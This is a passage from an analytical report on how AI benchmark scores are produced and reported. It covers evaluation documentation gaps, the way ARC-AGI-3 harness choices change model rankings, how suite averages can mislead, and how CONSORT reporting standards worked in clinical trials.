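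The main difficulty is that publishing items makes contamination more likely, though the researchers consider this manageable. One compromise for private benchmarks would be to publish results under anonymous item numbers, with only the general type of each item. The firm could still reweight the results and compare models, but nobody outside could check whether the answer keys were right.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common record for reporting evaluations. They reviewed 52 papers about evaluation practice, which contained 730 recommendations, and interviewed practitioners. Because people have rarely kept up with forms they fill in by hand, the researchers built software that collects most of the information from existing databases and publications.

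Each card shows where a score comes from. A headline might give GPT-5's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as 0.994. The card would show that this is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows which settings are missing, whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and whether sources disagree.

The researchers applied the system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that:

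- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test.
- For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- When several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

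The first two figures may be too pessimistic, because the software can miss information that a developer published in an unusual place. Only a small minority of results were reported by more than one organization, so the disagreement between organizations may not be typical. It is still worrying, because a gap that size could easily reverse the ranking of the firm's two candidates.

Documentation cards and item-level data releases would both make weak evidence easier to spot. Neither is standard practice yet, and even a complete card could describe a benchmark with the wrong mix of items.

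### Where each premise stands

The table compares the four premises behind the firm's forecast with these documents. "Agreed" means the point is in the network's completed guidance, EU law or the Code of Practice, and "drafted" means a government or standards body has at least circulated a draft on it.

| Premise | Agreed | Drafted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested cases represent the cases in use | Evaluators should check that a benchmark covers the relevant tasks. EU law requires sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems. | A NIST method for designing assessments around an organization's goals (AI 200-2), and a European standard on data quality | A way to decide how close a match is enough, and agreed guidance on sampling from real use |
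| The score is accurate and stable | Evaluators should report uncertainty, run several trials, and keep tuning items separate from scoring items. | More detailed advice on statistics and reporting (AI 800-2) | Minimum numbers of items and runs for a given claim, and a limit on faulty items |
| The test measures the ability in its name | Evaluators should define the ability, justify the tasks and state the limitations. | Advice on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to match (AI 800-2) | Shared definitions of abilities such as reasoning, and a rule for how much evidence is enough |
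| Performance carries over to use | Test conditions should resemble use. Signatories of the EU's Code must show external validity for models with systemic risk. | Advice on measuring how much AI helps people (SP 2400-801) | Completed guidance on agents and propensities, and a requirement to compare scores with results in use |

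## Whether the lack of agreed standards weakens confidence in results

The gaps in the last column of that table affect scores that people already use. An argument for trusting those scores less goes like this:

1. A score depends on choices that the evaluator makes, such as the prompts, settings and number of attempts.
2. No accepted rule fixes these choices or makes evaluators disclose them.
3. A reader therefore often can't tell whether two scores differ because of the systems or because of the procedures.
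4. So readers should have less confidence in published scores, and in suites, which are collections of benchmarks whose scores somebody combines.

AI evaluation largely lacks agreed standards. Official guidance recommends disclosing most of these choices, but few evaluators have to follow it. *EvalSafetyGap* reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, have standardized parts of refusal testing, but organizations otherwise use their own protocols.

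People who call for standards may want any of three things. A disclosure standard would require evaluators to report how they ran a test. A procedure standard would require them all to run it the same way. An evidence standard would set out what someone has to show before making a particular claim. For example, it might require a trial with real customers before anyone forecasts how a system will perform in use. Most objections to standards apply to only one or two of these.

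### One model, two scores

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 strongly supports the first premise. It consists of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical person needed. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that person, so a score of 70% doesn't mean it won 70% of the games.

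The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests leading models in two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup is the same for every model and lets the model decide what to write in its notes. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, this setup keeps their private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

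Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also from November, gives it 79% on the standard setup, so the higher figure presumably comes from an adapted one.

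| | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% | 18.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads by 8.7 points on the standard setup and trails by 2.3 on the adapted one. The smaller gap is weak evidence, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the adapted setup at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. A reader would prefer Fable based on the standard results alone, but would call the two models about equal based on the adapted results alone.

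The problem remains even when both models are tested the same way, because the procedure can suit one model better. Changing the setup helped Astra more than Fable, though Fable also had less room to improve.

An earlier dispute involved the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup ARC Prize used for GPT-5.6 Sol in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

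OpenAI said this put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16%. That comparison is doubtful because official scores for leading models come from hidden games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet in the official setup GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize replied that its standardized approach keeps comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the main point of dispute is whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the official setup wasn't neutral either.

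These cases also show how a reader can mistake a change of procedure for a change of model. ARC Prize's results table gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points. On the standard setup GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so if that setup had stayed much the same since July, about 55 points of the gain came from the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in its title. ("Harness" is another word for the setup.)

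A reader can make this correction only because ARC Prize published both scores. Most results don't come with enough detail for this, as Reuel and colleagues found.

How much confidence should fall depends on the size of the difference between scores. Suppose the firm finds its candidates' scores of 90.8% and 86.0% in two separate publications. If the procedures were equivalent, the 4.8-point lead would have a margin of error of ±2.8 points from chance alone, and the first assistant would almost certainly be better. Now suppose that neither publisher described its setup, and that unknown details typically shift each score by 3 points. The margin grows to about ±8.8 points. Without other information, the firm should still favor the first assistant, but the probability that it is better falls to about 86%. A 20-point lead would still be well outside the margin. The 3-point figure is a guess,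 and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the shift can be many times larger for agents.

### What an average inherits

A suite's average is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, so a fault in one benchmark affects the average in proportion to that benchmark's weight. Suppose someone averages Astra's and Fable's scores on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks. Both models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and on ARC-AGI-2 Astra scored 95.8% and Fable 93.8%. The result then depends on which ARC-AGI-3 scores they use.

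| ARC-AGI-3 scores used | Astra's average | Fable's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adapted | 98.1% | 96.7% | Astra by 1.4 |
| Both standard | 88.2% | 90.4% | Fable by 2.2 |
| Astra adapted, Fable standard | 98.1% | 90.4% | Astra by 7.7 |
| Astra standard, Fable adapted | 88.2% | 96.7% | Fable by 8.5 |

The mismatched pairs could arise if someone copied scores from different publishers without checking the setups. These pairs produce the largest leads in the table, in opposite directions.

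Equal weights don't give the benchmarks equal influence. ARC-AGI-1 makes up a third of this average but can't separate the two models. The problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together.

There is also no agreed reason to weight benchmarks equally. Suite makers could at least report how much the choice of weights affects the results. When both models use the standard setup, Astra scores 2 points higher than Fable on ARC-AGI-2 and 8.7 points lower on ARC-AGI-3, so it leads overall only if ARC-AGI-2 counts more than 4.35 times as much as ARC-AGI-3. Few people would choose such weights, so Fable's lead on the standard setup doesn't depend much on the weighting.

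Averaging across benchmarks reduces some errors. If ten benchmarks each have a quirk that shifts a model's score by about 3 points, and the quirks are unrelated, the average will typically be off by only about 1 point. But if the evaluator runs all ten with a setting that lowers the model's score by 3 points, the average will be 3 points too low. A suite that one organization runs with one piece of software is more exposed to this kind of error than a collection of separate studies.

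An average over safety tests can also conceal opposite faults. If one test uses harmful requests and another uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both average 50%. Desai and colleagues found little agreement among safety benchmarks, so an average over them may have no clear meaning. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting capability, behavior under attack and the developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

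A model that leads a carefully built index may still fall short of what a user needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own combined index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Sound results without a consensus

The argument doesn't hold for every individual result, because a well-documented evaluation can be sound even if nobody else uses its methods. ARC Prize, for example, has a testing policy under which its testing code is open source, its results pages include replays of a model's games, and three outside academics review its methods. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer take no part in decisions about testing that developer's models. The field hasn't agreed on either of ARC Prize's setups, but a reader can find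 out fairly precisely what the 70.3% and the 100% mean.

Such openness also makes problems easier to find. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run on the hidden games, but the runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791. ARC Prize either made an exception or hadn't updated its policy, and anyone can see the conflict because both figures are public. Readers still can't tell how much a score would vary, because each comes from a single run, and they can't repeat the test on the hidden games.

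This objection shows that a result can deserve trust without a procedure standard. But disclosure matters more when there is no standard, because readers need to know which method the evaluator used. The objection also doesn't settle what the result is evidence for. ARC Prize doesn't treat GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and are far simpler than the real world.

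### How a common rule can make evidence worse

An agreed procedure can be a bad one. If a standards body had required ARC Prize's July setup for testing agents, every evaluator would have discarded the models' reasoning after each move. ARC Prize could respond quickly to OpenAI's complaint because it was not bound by anyone else's rule, and about five weeks later it was reporting results from both setups. The European standards bodies, by comparison, missed their deadline for AI standards by many months.

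Small errors would spread in the same way. Desai and colleagues' instruction to answer in one word clashed with bAbI's two-word answers. If that instruction had been compulsory, other evaluators would have had to repeat the mistake.

Weak evaluation practices can persist even when no formal rule requires them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use after 2024. If the test had been an official standard, people would have had one more reason to keep using it.

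The same danger applies to evidence standards. Suppose a regulator had accepted a high score on medical exam questions as proof that a chatbot was ready to advise patients. Judging by the British trial described earlier, the regulator would have approved systems that didn't help their users. A poorly chosen disclosure standard does less damage. It might waste evaluators' time on pointless details, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using a better method.

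Developers can also train their models for a known standard. If everyone used ARC Prize's standard setup, developers could train models to write good notes in exactly that format. This would be harmless if the skill carried over to other long tasks, but the score alone couldn't show whether it did. On the hidden games, OpenAI's official standard score rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November, but those scores don't show how much of the gain came from practice on similar games.

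ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by keeping games hidden, requiring developers not to retain them, and releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year. A procedure standard could similarly specify how evaluators produce new test items instead of specifying the items themselves. An evidence standard is easier to game if it specifies a particular benchmark than if it requires results from actual use. Disclosing a test's settings while keeping its items private gives developers much less to train on than disclosing the items.

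Perhaps the best argument against a single procedure is that a result is better supported when different methods agree on it than when one method is repeated. Suppose each method has a bias of about 3 points, and chance adds about 2 points of error to each run. The average of ten runs of one method is typically off by about 3.1 points, because every run has the same bias. The average of one run each of three methods with unrelated biases is typically off by about 2.1 points.

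Others besides OpenAI also raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, and a combination of two Claude models reached 98.98%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. The agreement among these results is good evidence that the official setup had understated what these models could do with suitable software.

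These results are weaker evidence that the systems could do as well on unfamiliar games. Both OpenAI and Zeng and colleagues used the public games, which anyone can study in advance. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Although their methods differed, these advantages all push scores upward, so averaging the results wouldn't remove the bias.

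A procedure standard that allowed only one method would eliminate the evidence that comes from different methods agreeing. It could instead require one common setup and let evaluators add others, roughly as ARC Prize now does. Evaluators still need to disclose their methods so that readers can judge whether those that agree are really different.

### What reporting rules changed in medicine

Medical researchers had a similar problem with clinical trials, and they began with a disclosure standard. In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a report on a randomized trial should contain. It doesn't specify which design to use. Under one item, researchers should describe how they kept each patient's upcoming treatment secret from the person enrolling patients. Without this "allocation concealment", a doctor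 could steer healthier patients toward the new drug.

Poor reporting of such details is a warning sign. *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates* (Savović, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that trials with inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 7% on average. AI researchers have no comparable figure for undisclosed settings, so the 3 points in the firm's example had to be a guess.

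Reporting improved only slowly after CONSORT. *The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) compared 519 trial reports from December 2000 with 616 from December 2006. The share that described allocation concealment rose from 18% to 25%, and the share that explained the sample size from 27% to 45%.

A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of the effect of CONSORT, a reporting checklist for clinical trials. In journals that endorsed the checklist, 45% of trials adequately described allocation concealment, compared with 22% in other journals. The checklist may not explain the whole difference, because endorsing journals may have attracted better trials anyway, and few of the evaluations adjusted for this.

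A journal's endorsement of a standard also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks whether papers follow it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. In 58 of the trials, the reported outcomes differed enough from the planned ones that the team wrote to the journals to correct the record. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

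AI evaluation has fewer gatekeepers than medicine because developers can announce scores on their own websites without an editor. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the setup. Organizations that verify scores could do part of an editor's job. For example, ARC Prize already allows developers to display its "Verified" badge only beside scores it has verified, and it could also require them to name the setup beside those scores.
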